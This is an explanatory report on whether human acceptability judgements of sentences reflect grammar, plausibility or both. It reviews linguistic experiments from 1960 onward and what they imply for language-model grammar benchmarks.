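# Do acceptability judgements measure grammar alone? Plausibility, sentence ratings and the benchmarks built on them

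## What grammatical, acceptable and plausible mean, and how sentences are rated

An acceptability judgement is a speaker's report of how good a sentence of their language sounds. Linguists have long used these judgements as their main evidence about syntax, the way words combine into sentences, and builders of language models now use them to test what a model has learned about grammar. But people may rate a sentence low because it breaks a grammatical rule or because it describes something absurd, and the rating alone does not show which.

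*Grammaticality* is whether a sentence conforms to a speaker's grammar, the system of rules the speaker has in mind, mostly without being aware of it. This has little to do with the advice in school textbooks. *Acceptability* is how good the sentence seems to the speaker. *Plausibility* is how sensible or likely the situation described by the sentence is. Researchers measure both acceptability and plausibility by asking people. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), for example, draws on participants' ratings of how probable a scenario was. The rating form in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) instead defines plausibility as how likely a text is to appear in real online content, so a fairy tale about a talking wolf would count as plausible. This report uses the word to describe the event, not the text.

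### Sentences that pull the notions apart

| Sentence | Follows the rules? | Describes a sensible situation? | Sounds good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat climbed up the tree | yes | yes | yes |
| Colorless green ideas sleep furiously | yes | no | no |
| The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt | yes | yes | no |
| More people have been to Russia than I have | no | not as worded | yes |
| Furiously sleep ideas green colorless | no | no | no |

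In *Syntactic Structures*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1957) compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Both strings are nonsense, but English speakers read the first with the intonation of a normal sentence and the second like a list of unrelated words. Chomsky concluded that "grammatical" cannot mean "meaningful". He argued that it cannot mean "probable" either, because presumably neither string had ever occurred in English. Similarly, a speaker may never have heard "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", but knows at once that only "whale" makes a grammatical sentence. Chomsky reported no experiment, because he meant the examples to be obvious.

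"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but does not sound right. Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, class it as unacceptable because people struggle to give the whole sentence a coherent meaning. They add that a context can improve it, for example if the green ideas are environmental ones that are colourless because nobody works hard enough on them.

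A sentence about ordinary events can still be hard to understand. Inserting a clause after "rat" in "the rat ate the malt" gives "the rat the cat killed ate the malt", which is fine. Inserting another after "cat" gives "the rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", which is nearly impossible to follow. Linguists call this centre-embedding, because each clause sits in the middle of another. Fodor (2013), in *Pronouncing and comprehending center-embedded sentences*, points out that such sentences become easy when the clauses follow one another, as in "The dog chased the cat that killed the rat that ate the malt". Researchers still disagree about the cause of the difficulty. One early proposal was that a perceptual routine can interrupt itself only once. Another was that listeners struggle to treat the middle noun as the subject of one clause and the object of the next. Fodor's explanation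 is that people cannot give the nested sentence a rhythm that fits its structure.

The Russia sentence is the opposite case, because people accept it despite its defect. Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues (2018), in *The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion*, explain the defect by contrasting the sentence with "More people have been to Russia than elephants have", which compares the number of people with the number of elephants. "Than I have" supplies no second number to compare. Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, had 494 American English speakers rate sentences and could not distinguish the ratings of "More students have been to Russia than I have" from those of a well-formed control sentence. Ratings were much lower for the version with "than the teacher has", which has the same defect.

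Their explanation gives meaning a large part. A reader who meets an odd string works out what the writer probably meant, weighing how likely someone is to intend a message against how easily that message could have come out garbled:

P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

Zhang and colleagues asked another 199 people to repair such sentences with as few edits as possible. Around 80% of the repairs made sense, and at least half of all repairs turned the sentence into a comparison of how *often* people had done something. So people can rate an ungrammatical sentence higher because it is close to one that makes sense, just as they can rate a grammatical sentence lower because it is nonsense.

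### Why grammaticality has to be inferred

In 1957 Chomsky wrote "grammatical, i.e., acceptable to a native speaker", but eight years later, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, he separated the two. He distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from *performance*, the use of it in actual situations, where memory is limited, attention wanders and people make slips. Grammaticality is a matter of competence, but judging a sentence is a kind of performance, like speaking or listening. Chomsky also warned that speakers' reports about their own knowledge of the language may be wrong.

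It follows that nobody can judge grammaticality directly. For this reason, Schütze (2019), in *The empirical base of linguistics* (first published in 1996), calls "grammaticality judgment" a misnomer, though he keeps using the term because everyone else does. He borrows Chomsky's analogy with litmus paper, which gives evidence that a substance is an acid but is not how chemists define acids. A low rating is likewise evidence that a sentence is ungrammatical, but a linguist has to rule out other possible causes before concluding that it is.

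That step leaves room for abuse. A linguist whose theory wrongly excludes a sentence can always claim that something outside the grammar made people like it, and Schütze considers such a claim unfalsifiable until someone understands what those outside factors are and how they work. Centre-embedding is an example of the argument made properly. A grammar of English could include a rule that counts levels of nesting and forbids too many, but the rule would explain nothing else in the language, so a limit on processing is the more likely cause. The linguist James McCawley thought that once you know why a sentence is bad, calling it grammatical or ungrammatical adds nothing. Schütze replies that the cause already determines which label applies, and that a theory of one part of the mind is better if it doesn't have to explain another part as well.

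The spread of ratings along a scale, known as gradience, also doesn't show that the grammar itself comes in degrees. Schütze and Sprouse, in *Judgment Data*, a chapter on research methods, cite experiments in which people gave consistent graded ratings of how good an example of an even number various numbers were, even though they knew that a number is either even or not. They may have been rating how typical each number was. Plausibility is one of the factors that could similarly produce graded ratings of sentences, even if the grammar itself is not graded.

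### How a rating experiment runs

The study by Zhang and colleagues follows the usual pattern. They reused 30 items from an earlier experiment, each a sentence in six versions ("than I have", "than we have", "than the teacher has" and so on). Experiments need many items because the hypothesis is about a type of sentence, while each individual sentence differs in its words and plausibility. Schütze and Sprouse recommend eight or more wordings where possible. Each participant saw only one version of each item. A rotation known as a Latin square gave each person five sentences of each type and spread the ratings evenly over all the versions. The experimenters mixed the 30 test sentences with 64 fillers, which are unrelated sentences that make it harder to guess what the study is about. Well-chosen fillers also encourage people to use the whole scale.

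Schütze and Sprouse report general agreement that instructions should tell participants to ignore schoolbook rules, how likely anyone is to say the sentence, and whether its content is true or plausible. Participants are commonly asked to imagine a friend saying the sentence and to judge whether the friend would sound like a native speaker. Asking whether a sentence is understandable is a bad idea, since "What did he wanted?" is clear but ungrammatical. Zhang and colleagues asked "How natural is the sentence above?", with seven labelled answers from "extremely unnatural" to "extremely natural". That wording does not exclude plausibility. Participants first completed two practice trials, and they answered a yes/no question about each sentence so that people who were not reading could be identified. Of 500 recruits, 494 passed the checks, which left 14,820 ratings of test sentences.

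People use scales differently. Some never go below 3, others give a 7 to almost nothing. The standard remedy is to convert each rating to a *z-score*, using that person's own mean and standard deviation (a measure of how widely their ratings spread):

z = (rating − the person's mean) ÷ the person's standard deviation

A generous rater might have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a harsher one a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. A 6 from the generous rater and a 5 from the harsher one both become z = +1, because each score is one standard deviation above that rater's mean. The experimenter then averages the z-scores for each sentence type, over people and items, and tests whether the averages differ. Zhang and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to the raw scores that does not assume equal steps between the points of the scale.

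Converting ratings to z-scores corrects for how each person uses the scale, and averaging evens out accidents of wording, but neither removes the effect of plausibility. If every sentence of one type describes something odder than its counterpart, that type's average rating will be lower for that reason alone.

A better protection is a factorial design, which varies two things at once. Schütze and Sprouse illustrate it with the question "What did you make the claim that John bought?", which breaks a rule about where question words can come from. Suppose people rate it higher with "which book" in place of "what". Before concluding that "which book" repairs the violation, the experimenter must make the same swap in a harmless sentence, "What did you claim that John bought?", and subtract the gain there from the gain in the first sentence. The remainder is the part of the gain specific to the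 violation. The same subtraction can cancel the effect of plausibility if an odd meaning lowers the rating by the same number of points in every version. It won't near the bottom of the scale, because a sentence already rated close to 1 can't fall much further, which is called a floor effect.

### Rating against forced choice

In a forced-choice task, people see two sentences and pick the better one. The task is good at detecting small differences. Sprouse and Almeida, whose results Schütze and Sprouse summarise, used 48 contrasts from a syntax textbook to estimate how many participants, at one judgement per condition, would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect. For 95% of the contrasts, forced choice needed 11 participants, while magnitude estimation, in which people rate each sentence relative to a reference sentence, needed 35.

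That gap may explain at least one failed replication. Linguists had noticed that a doubly centre-embedded sentence can sound better if one of its verbs is missing, but a later study using ratings did not find this difference. Sprouse and Almeida estimated that a numerical task would need at least 78 participants to detect it reliably.

Forced choice doesn't show where either sentence falls on the acceptability scale. If 80% of people prefer one sentence to another, both may still be terrible. How well the method controls for plausibility depends entirely on the pair. When the two sentences share nearly all their words and their message, as in the minimal pairs of some benchmarks, the content can hardly explain the choice. But if they describe different events, people may well choose the sentence about the more likely event.

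### Three claims about mixing

The complaint that "judgements mix grammar and plausibility" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one need not support the others.

(a) *Implausibility shifts ratings.* Researchers can test this by comparing the average ratings of sentences that share a structure but differ in their words, so that some describe ordinary events and others odd ones. A drop of a tenth of a point for the odd sentences would matter little, but a drop as large as the one caused by an agreement error would be a concern.

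(b) *Speakers cannot set meaning aside even when asked.* To test this, an experimenter tells some participants to judge only structure and checks whether they still rate sentences with odd content lower. If they don't, (a) was true only because nobody had told people what to ignore. Schütze and Sprouse report that experienced experimenters doubt instructions change much, but admit that the formal evidence is thin. They cite a comparison by Wayne Cowart, in which ordinary instructions and a request to judge sentences as if for a term paper produced much the same pattern of ratings. That request concerned schoolbook correctness, so the result bears on plausibility only indirectly. Work with children is more suggestive. Schütze describes a 1980 study by Hakes of children aged four to eight, in which the youngest accepted whatever they understood and somewhat older ones judged by whether the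 situation was true or desirable. Some eight-year-olds still rejected sentences for being false, and Schütze notes that adults do not entirely abandon the habit.

(c) *Ratings reflect a single underlying quality.* On this view, people judge both grammar and meaning by one overall sense of how good a sentence is. This can be tested by having people rate the same sentences on two scales, one for grammar and one for sense. If the view is right, both scales must put the sentences in the same order, apart from noise. A single reliable reversal would refute it, for example if people rated "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" above "What did he wanted?" on grammar but below it on sense. A high correlation between the scales would not establish the view, because everyday sentences score well on both and scrambled words score badly on both.

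If (c) is true, then (b) is too, because people cannot set aside something they cannot distinguish from the rest. But (b) could be true without (c), because people might distinguish grammar from sense quite well and still let one affect their ratings of the other.

### Two users of a gold standard

A gold standard is the set of labels or ratings that count as the right answers in a test. Linguists use one to test a theory. Chomsky proposed in 1957 that a grammar must get the clear cases right, both sentences and non-sentences, and that the simplest grammar that does so could then be used to decide the doubtful ones. A linguist working this way usually needs only a difference between two sentence types, so a plausibility penalty that falls equally on both does no harm. However, the linguist may mistake nonsense for ungrammaticality and add a rule that the language does not have. This risk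 is greatest where grammar and meaning are hard to separate, as with a verb's restrictions on its object ("drink" requires a liquid).

Replication does not remove that danger. Sprouse and Almeida retested 469 judgements from a textbook on 440 people without training in linguistics, and at most 2% failed to replicate. This is strong evidence that the judgements are stable, but it does not show what causes them, since people would presumably give the sentence about green ideas a low rating in every replication.

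The labels matter more when engineers test a model, because a program compares the model's sentence scores with the human answers and nobody asks why people disliked a particular item. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports correlations of 0.70 to 0.74 between averaged human ratings and the scores of BERT and XLNet, two early transformer models. If plausibility influences the ratings, a model can achieve part of such a correlation by tracking plausibility.

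Something similar happens inside models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The probes also responded to acceptability more generally, although grammaticality remained the stronger signal. That is fine for an engineer who wants to predict which sentences readers will like, but it is a problem when someone offers a high score as proof that the model knows grammar.

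## The early questionnaires that asked about grammar and meaning separately

The simplest way to find out whether people can tell grammar from meaning is to ask them about each separately. Experimenters began doing this in 1960, and Schütze reviewed their results in a short passage of his 1996 book. He changed some wording and references for the 2016 reissue but added no later research, so anyone who cites "Schütze 2016" on grammar and meaning is relying on experiments from 1960 to 1986.

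### Two experiments on the same 36 strings

Maclay and Sleator (1960) wanted to know whether people could judge grammar without being swayed by meaning or by how often a sentence occurs. They recorded 36 strings of words of six types. Some were ordinary sentences, some were grammatical nonsense like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and some were jumbles like "Label break to calmed about and". Others broke rules taught at school, such as those about "I" and "me", but were normal in casual speech. Students answered yes or no when asked whether a string was grammatical, meaningful or ordinary. Apparently nobody explained the three words to them.

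For the grammatical nonsense, significantly more people said yes to "grammatical" than to "meaningful" or "ordinary". Across all the types, people said yes to a property more often for strings designed to have it than for strings designed to lack it. Maclay and Sleator concluded that people judged grammar independently of the other two properties.

The percentages are less impressive, because people judged the grammatical nonsense to be grammatical in only about half of their answers, and 3 of the 21 accepted "Label break to calmed about and". They also accepted the sentences that broke school rules about half the time. Those sentences made perfect sense, so people must have rejected them for some reason other than absurdity, and they may have rejected the nonsense for the same reason.

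Schütze writes as though every participant had answered all three questions, and he praises the design for letting people object to a string's meaning separately from its grammar. Taylor gives a different account in *An Investigation into the Relationship of Grammatical Judgments to Written Composition* (1965), a master's thesis written five years after the experiment. He describes 57 students in three groups, each of which judged the strings by only one criterion. If so, the 21 people were presumably the grammar group, and they had no separate way to object to the meaning.

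Using separate groups does have an advantage, because someone who answers both questions about the same string may suspect that the experimenter wants two different answers. But the gap between "grammatical" and "meaningful" could still arise if people judged a single overall quality and set a lower threshold for calling a string grammatical than for calling it meaningful. To rule this out, an experimenter would also need strings that more people call meaningful than grammatical, and Schütze mentions no such result.

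Vetter, Volovecky and Howell (1979) thought the statistics did not justify Maclay and Sleator's conclusion. They reused the 36 strings in a design that let them test directly whether the answers were independent. They found much of the earlier pattern again. Types of string that were supposed to differ only in grammar got significantly different answers about grammar, and the same held for the other two properties. However, the answers were not fully independent. Answers about ordinariness were related to answers about grammar in some conditions and to answers about meaning in others.

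Schütze takes this as a sign that the factors influence each other. But both links he reports involve ordinariness, and he reports none between grammar and meaning. One would expect a link between grammar and ordinariness even if people judged both correctly. People seldom hear badly ungrammatical strings, so the correct answer to both questions would often be the same.

### What people took "grammatical" to mean

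Vetter and colleagues' high-school-age participants also explained how they had decided. To judge grammar, some looked at the punctuation, some asked whether the string made sense or was "smooth", and some relied on what they had learned in elementary school. To judge meaning, they considered pauses, whether the words could be rearranged into something sensible, and whether the string was true or could happen. One judged ordinariness by whether the word order would be natural in French, and another considered how the words were typed. Only a few of the explanations resembled what the experimenters had in mind.

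The experimenters tried to be clearer than their predecessors. In one condition they added that "grammatical" meant "acceptable English", but that definition still allows nearly all of the criteria above.

Maclay and Sleator's students probably disagreed about what the word meant too. Quirk and Svartvik pointed out that 14% of the students accepted "Label break to calmed about and", not far below the 19% who accepted "Nor if I have anything to do with it", a normal reply in conversation. With rates that close, the students can't all have been judging whether a string follows the rules of spoken English.

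Linguists agree no better, though for a different reason. Levelt (1974), in the third volume of *Formal Grammars in Linguistics and Psycholinguistics*, observes that a linguist trained in Chomsky's 1957 theory will call the sentence about green ideas grammatical. One trained in his 1965 theory will call it ungrammatical, because the syntax in that theory restricts which kinds of words can go together. A follower of generative semantics, a later school that treated these restrictions as part of meaning, will call it grammatical. In such a case the linguist's judgement can't test the theory, because the judgement follows from the theory.

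Levelt also gave 24 trained linguists 14 sentences from published papers and asked which ones the papers had marked as ungrammatical. The linguists were only half as likely to choose a marked sentence as an unmarked one. None of them was a native speaker of English, and they saw the sentences without their original context, so the result is a reason for caution about expert judgements but doesn't measure how unreliable they are.

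Schütze concludes that the participants in the questionnaires did not share one notion of "grammatical". He thinks this might invalidate everything else Vetter and colleagues found, and he is tempted to have all studies of this kind repeated with better instructions. If he is right, the low scores for nonsense may not show that participants were unable to set meaning aside. A pupil who believes that "grammatical" means "makes sense" will reject the sentence about green ideas, and nobody had asked that pupil to ignore meaning.

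### When most people accept nonsense

In some other experiments, people judged meaningless sentences grammatical much more often. In 1965 Coleman reanalysed data that the linguist Archibald Hill had published in 1961, and found that people had judged 86.6% of the meaningless sentences grammatical. This was significantly more than chance, and Coleman inferred that Hill's participants could tell grammar from meaning.

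Hill himself was doubtful. In Taylor's summary, he argued that people who hear normal word order and intonation reinterpret any word that doesn't fit, so that the string makes some kind of sense, and then judge the repaired version. Similarly, listeners who hear Chomsky's string "I saw a fragile of" read with the intonation of a statement may accept it because they take "of" for a noun they don't know. If Hill is right, people may accept nonsense because they have found a meaning for it, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that they ignored meaning.

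The 86.6% figure also needs a baseline. If the same people had accepted 99% of ordinary sentences, the lack of meaning would still have lowered acceptance by about 12 percentage points. A result above chance shows only that the drop was not large enough to make most people say no.

Taylor's own experiment provides such a comparison. He played 30 strings to 140 final-year pupils at a high school in Washington State and asked whether each was a grammatical sentence. He first gave them two practice strings made from the same five words. He told them that "Home dived cleanly stones fresh" was ungrammatical and "Fresh stones dived cleanly home" was grammatical, so they knew that nonsense could count as grammatical. The table gives some of his results.

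| String | Kind | Pupils who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| A collision made the scene a shambles | ordinary | 118 (84%) |
| Steel yourself to the water | ordinary | 108 (77%) |
| Remorseful destiny forbids fresh interpretations | odd meaning | 134 (96%) |
| Exercise can make the lamp ambitious | odd meaning | 118 (84%) |
| Reality is a fretful orange | odd meaning | 116 (83%) |
| The nainies congoled several reps of unclathed wallers | invented words | 86 (61%) |
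| Three grouns niggled to the fren | invented words | 40 (29%) |
| Lobby no straw recover in were keeps | jumble | 14 (10%) |
| The quit self an very brings | jumble | 7 (5%) |

The pupils accepted the sentence about an ambitious lamp exactly as often as an ordinary one about a collision. Taylor had encouraged them to say yes when in doubt, but they accepted the jumbles at most 10% of the time. The sentences about the lamp and remorseful destiny were among the most accepted of his odd sentences, however. Only 33 pupils accepted "Reminisce the glass a wreath", which he also counted as grammatical. But "reminisce" doesn't normally take two objects, so pupils who rejected the sentence may have been objecting to its grammar. Hill could also reply that the sentence about remorseful destiny was accepted so often because it sounds like poetry and is easy to interpret.

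The other sentences in a test also affect how often people accept a sentence. In an experiment by Snow (1975), people judged 20 target sentences mixed with either clearly good sentences or awful ones. When the other sentences were awful, more people accepted 18 of the 20 targets, and acceptance rose by 11.7% on average. The 50% in Maclay and Sleator's experiment and the 86.6% in Hill's data come from different strings, people and instructions, so they don't contradict each other, and neither is a general acceptance rate for grammatical nonsense.

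Danks and Glucksberg (1970) had participants rate strings on a 10-point scale instead of giving yes/no answers. Participants rated the strings for one of four properties: grammaticality, meaningfulness, ordinariness or familiarity. Danks and Glucksberg did not define these terms. They analysed the ratings using principal components analysis, a statistical method for finding the separate dimensions behind a set of related measurements. Participants treated "ordinary" and "familiar" as the same thing. Meaningfulness was related to familiarity but independent of grammaticality.

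This is better evidence against claim (c) of the previous section, that people judge a single quality, because it doesn't depend on how readily people answer yes. A single overall impression would have made the two ratings rise and fall together. Danks and Glucksberg used data from Coleman, whose strings ranged from "Think apron the wits for about" to "The dust could always be Disneyland". The meaning ratings were related to familiarity, so they can't have been pure noise, even if they varied little because hardly any of the strings made sense. But the finding applies mainly to odd strings and may not hold for everyday sentences.

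### How meaning could affect a judgement of grammar

The linguist Elizabeth Cowper suggested one explanation to Schütze. People who notice that a sentence is meaningless want to say so, and if the experimenter doesn't ask about meaning, they will probably express it in their answer about something else, such as grammar. Schütze cites no test of this, but one would be easy to run. Half the participants would rate only grammar, and the other half would rate the same strings for both grammar and sense. If Cowper is right, the second group should give nonsense higher marks for grammar. According to Taylor, the students in the 1960 experiment were all asked only about grammar, which may partly explain why grammatical nonsense scored so low.

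Ignoring meaning may also take effort. Bialystok (1986) argued that judging a grammatical but absurd sentence requires more control of attention than judging an ungrammatical sentence that makes sense. Her evidence was that bilingual children did better on the absurd sentences than monolingual children did. This supports her argument only if bilingual children control their attention better, which was itself a claim. Ryan and Ledger (1984) suggested that grammatical errors are likewise harder to correct in false sentences than in true ones, because the person has to ignore the falsehood.

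Schütze combined such findings into a model of what happens when someone judges a sentence. He assumed that apart from grammar itself, the influences on a judgement are not peculiar to language, so any oddity in how people judge sentences could have a counterpart in how they judge other things. The process has up to three phases:

1. *Parsing.* The person tries to understand the sentence much as they would in conversation, using their grammar, their general knowledge and a limited short-term memory.
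2. *Decision.* The person settles on an answer or a rating. Here they may use rules remembered from school, or try to imagine a situation in which somebody would say the sentence.
3. *Diagnosis.* The person sometimes works out consciously what was wrong. This explanation need not match the real cause of the rating.

One strategy people may use is to consider whether the situation a sentence describes is true or plausible, although Schütze leaves open how much this affects their judgements. He suspects that general knowledge matters less here than in conversation, because people judging a sentence may set aside whether it is true.

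He also suggests that degrees of acceptability could reflect how fast the mind analyses a sentence, though he means "speed" partly as a metaphor. On this account, the mind tries several analyses at once and the fastest wins. Breaking a rule slows an analysis down, and breaking a basic rule, such as one that requires a noun in a certain position, slows it more than breaking a restriction on meaning does. This would explain why people sometimes reject grammatical sentences that are hard to analyse. In an experiment by Warner and Glass (1987), people accepted sentences such as "Before the boy kills the man the dog bites strikes" only 25% of the time, no more often than ungrammatical ones.

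In this model, meaning could affect a rating in two ways. People might deliberately consider whether the sentence makes sense, which clear instructions should be able to prevent. Or sensible content might make the sentence easier to process, so that it sounds better before they deliberately consider anything, and instructions might do little to prevent that.

The model doesn't specify how strong either effect is. Frank Keller, in a 1999 review of the book, complained that it was only a diagram, with no precise account of how the parts interact and no computer implementation. He added that no experiment had tested it specifically, which Schütze admits. The model is compatible with a large effect of plausibility, a small one or none, so it isn't further evidence that plausibility has an effect.

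### How to avoid the same problems

Much of Schütze's practical advice deals with the problems that spoiled the early questionnaires. Instructions should state which reasons for disliking a sentence count and which don't. They should include an example of a good sentence that is meaningless and a bad one that is easy to understand, with an explanation of each, but still be short enough for people to read. In practice trials, participants should think aloud so that the experimenter can correct anyone using the wrong criterion. Some misunderstandings are hard to foresee. In one study by Birdsong, participants said that an item was not a sentence because it was a question.

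Following Cowper's idea, he recommends considering separate scales for grammaticality, style, how likely the sentence is to occur in conversation, and how certain the participant is. People can then express their other objections without lowering the grammar rating. But the extra scales could also make people think about matters they would otherwise have ignored. He offers no experiment that compares ratings with and without the extra scales.

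Researchers can also ask people to correct the sentences they reject. The corrections show whether people objected to the meaning, as when they change "green ideas" to "new ideas", or to the grammar, as when they mistakenly change "sleep" to "sleeps". Schütze warns that people may then accept sentences to save themselves work. He suggests giving them an equivalent task for the sentences they accept, such as paraphrasing them.

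He has similar advice about the sentences themselves:

- Use roughly equal numbers of good and bad sentences, so that people don't fall into a habit of saying yes or no.
- Tell participants that all the words are common ones, so that nobody takes "of" for an unknown noun.
- Provide a context in which the sentence would be natural, unless this defeats the purpose of the experiment. Otherwise each person has to imagine one, and some will be better at it than others.
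- Avoid needless strangeness. One published example, about a proton that falls in love with a striped electron, distracts people from the grammatical point it was supposed to illustrate.
- When looking for a small difference between two sentences, match them as closely as possible on everything else, including plausibility.

The last of these is the safest protection against the effects of plausibility, because it works even if people can't ignore meaning when told to. But researchers have to establish that the two sentences are equally plausible, usually by asking another group of people.

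### Does the book support the way people cite it?

In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) compare human ratings of sentences with the probabilities that language models give them. To explain what the ratings reflect, they write that "acceptability judgments vary with both grammatical well-formedness and meaning plausibility", and cite Schütze.

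His evidence for the part about well-formedness is good. Even when people disagreed about what "grammatical" meant, they accepted well-formed types of string more often than ill-formed ones, and Vetter and colleagues replicated this. Taylor's pupils clearly distinguished nonsense with normal structure from jumbled words.

The evidence for the claim about plausibility is much weaker, partly because the questionnaires asked whether strings were *meaningful* or *ordinary*, not whether they were plausible. "The man bit the dog" is meaningful but describes an unlikely event, while "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" hardly describes an event at all. None of the questionnaires compared likely and unlikely events in sentences with the same structure. Even on meaningfulness, their results are mixed. Danks and Glucksberg found that meaningfulness was independent of grammaticality, while the links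 Vetter and colleagues found involved ordinariness.

Researchers did not agree on what meaningfulness was. Scott and Mills (1973) found that it had no significant effect on whether people accepted rearranged sentences, but they measured it by how frequent the words were. Their result therefore doesn't show whether people's acceptance depended on the sentences making sense.

Levelt and colleagues (1977) asked people to judge new Dutch compound words. People rated compounds as more grammatical when they could easily picture what the compounds referred to. McCawley interpreted this to mean that the participants thought they were reporting on grammar but were really reporting how well they had imagined a context. This is the clearest sign in the book that content can change a judgement of grammar. However, the items were single words, and being easy to picture is different from being likely.

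Greenbaum (1977) changed words in 50 sentences while keeping the structure the same. For 47 of them, 70% of people rated the two versions within one point of each other on a 5-point scale. Schütze considers this effect fairly small. But Greenbaum wasn't trying to make the sentences implausible, so stranger word choices might have made a bigger difference.

In another of Greenbaum's experiments, 87 people estimated how frequent various sentences were in English and rated their acceptability a week later. The two averages for each sentence were never more than a point apart. This could mean that familiar constructions sound better, but participants may also have thought they were answering the same question in different words. How often people use a construction is also a separate matter from how often the event it describes happens.

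Schütze's conclusion is more cautious than the citation suggests. He finds "at least suggestive evidence" that almost every feature of the sentences and the procedure affects judgements, and lists meaningfulness among the features that *might* do so. He also notes that few studies had shown these influences changing the overall pattern of judgements, for example by reversing the ranking of two sentence types. He writes that not much will be certain about the other factors until experimenters improve their instructions. The book therefore supports the claim that well-formedness affects judgements and gives some reason to suspect that meaning does too, but it does not establish that plausibility affects them or by how much.

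He also raises the possibility, which the short version leaves out, that people judge fully grammatical sentences without paying much attention to meaning but rate some ungrammatical ones higher if they can work out what the speaker meant. The good ratings for "More students have been to Russia than I have" would fit this.

Hu and colleagues expect that when a good sentence and a bad one convey the same message, the difference between their ratings depends mainly on the error. Like the subtraction in a factorial design, this requires plausibility to shift both ratings equally. But suppose a plausible message raises the bad sentence's rating from 2 to 3 on a 7-point scale and leaves the good sentence's rating at 6. The difference then falls from 4 points to 3, although the grammatical error hasn't changed.

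## Sentences that break a verb's selectional restrictions

Before measuring how far plausibility distorts judgements of grammar, an experimenter has to decide which defects are grammatical. That is easy for "What did he wanted?" but hard for "Jill's dog comforted her old truck", an example from *Exploring syntactic and semantic acceptability* (Häussler and Juzek, 2021). The second sentence is fine with "monitored" instead of "comforted", so the problem is the verb. "Comfort" needs an object with feelings, just as "drink" needs a liquid. Linguists call such a requirement a *selectional restriction*.

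Suppose people rate the sentence with "monitored" 6 out of 7 and the one with "comforted" 3. We can't tell from these ratings whether plausibility lowered the second one. If selectional restrictions are rules of grammar, people are reacting to a grammatical error, and plausibility plays no part in the 3-point drop. If the restrictions only reflect what we know about trucks, the sentence with "comforted" is grammatical, and its implausibility causes the whole drop.

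### Chomsky's three kinds of deviance

In *Aspects*, Chomsky treated selectional restrictions as part of syntax. His grammar gives each word a list of features. Those for "frighten" mark it as a verb that takes an object and accepts an abstract subject and an animate object. In this account, a sentence is more deviant if the wrong word violates a more general feature. Chomsky illustrated this by replacing the verb in "Sincerity may frighten the boy". The psychologist Timothy Moore later wrote similar sentences for an experiment published in 1972.

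| Defect | Chomsky's example | Moore's example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word category (a noun in place of a verb) | Sincerity may virtue the boy | Smart voters uncle honest politicians |
| Wrong complement type (an object after a verb that takes none) | Sincerity may elapse the boy | Noisy dogs growl night animals |
| Broken selectional restriction (a subject that can't admire or believe) | Sincerity may admire the boy | Catchy slogans believe unwary citizens |

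Chomsky thought that people also interpret these sentences differently. They can often understand a sentence that breaks a selectional restriction figuratively, by analogy with a normal sentence, as when they understand "misery loves company" on the model of "John loves company". They have no normal sentence on which to model "John elapsed that Bill will come".

He meant this as a scale of grammaticality, not a prediction about ratings, and he says in the same book that the scales of grammaticality and acceptability don't coincide. Psychologists tested the hierarchy with ratings anyway. Schütze calls these experiments "somewhat misguided" and complains that researchers counted ratings as evidence when the ratings fitted the theory and otherwise blamed performance. The experiments still show how people react to broken selectional restrictions compared with plainer errors.

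### How people rated the three kinds

Downey and Hakes (1968) had people rate sentences from 0 ("completely acceptable") to 3 ("completely unacceptable"). The average ratings followed Chomsky's order, but the difference between wrong word categories and wrong complement types was not significant. People rated sentences with broken selectional restrictions as more acceptable than sentences with the wrong complement type, but found them harder to recall correctly.

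Stolz (1969) repeated the study with some good sentences added, and told participants to count odd meanings as well as faulty form. From worst to best, the order was:

1. random strings
2. wrong complement types
3. broken selectional restrictions
4. grammatical sentences that are true by definition
5. grammatical sentences that make a true claim about the world

The last two groups were both grammatical, so any real difference between them came from content. Given those instructions, one can't attribute the low ratings for sentences that break selectional restrictions to grammar either.

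Moore told his raters that a sentence was acceptable if it "could occur in normal, everyday usage". They gave acceptable sentences a 1 and gave higher scores, up to 20, to worse ones. His three levels of violation received mean scores of 13.5, 11.0 and 9.2. These scores support Chomsky less than they seem to, because Moore's levels match Chomsky's three kinds only when the wrong word is the verb, as in the table above. Moore also wrote sentences in which the wrong word was a noun, and he didn't think that nouns could violate a rule about complement types. In those sentences, the middle and mildest levels were both violations of selectional restrictions. The noun clashed with the verb in the middle level ("Sensible ideas distrust public officials") and with its own adjective in the mildest ("Nosey ditches annoy suburb dwellers").

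So a wrong complement type can be compared with a broken selectional restriction only in the sentences with a wrong verb, and there the two ratings did not differ significantly. This result contradicted several earlier studies. Moore suggested that those studies had not controlled where in the sentence the violation occurred.

Moore found the same gap in a reaction-time experiment. People saw a sentence with a word missing, such as "Smart voters ___ honest politicians", then saw the word and decided as fast as they could whether it completed the sentence appropriately. Moore expected them to reject severe errors faster, because a subtle error takes more checking. Overall they were faster, but they took about as long to reject "believe" in the sentence about slogans as "growl" in the one about dogs. Clashes between a noun and its adjective took longer to reject. Moore concluded that people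 first check how the verb fits its subject and object, and only then check inside the noun phrases.

If he is right, people check a verb's selectional restrictions at the same stage as its complement type. That may not be a reason to put both in the grammar, because Moore deliberately avoided the word "grammatical" in his instructions and explained that some sentences were inappropriate because of their meaning, so his participants were looking for both kinds of problem from the start. His sentences also differed in ways unrelated to the violations. "Catchy slogans believe unwary citizens" and "Sensible ideas distrust public officials" have the same defect, yet people took significantly longer to reject the first.

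Moore and Biederman (1979) then combined two defects in one sentence, as in "Old houses quarrel valuable relics", where houses can't quarrel and "quarrel" can't take a direct object. People rejected such sentences about as quickly as sentences with a single defect, but rated them worse when they had unlimited time. A broken selectional restriction can apparently lower a rating even when the sentence already contains a plainer error.

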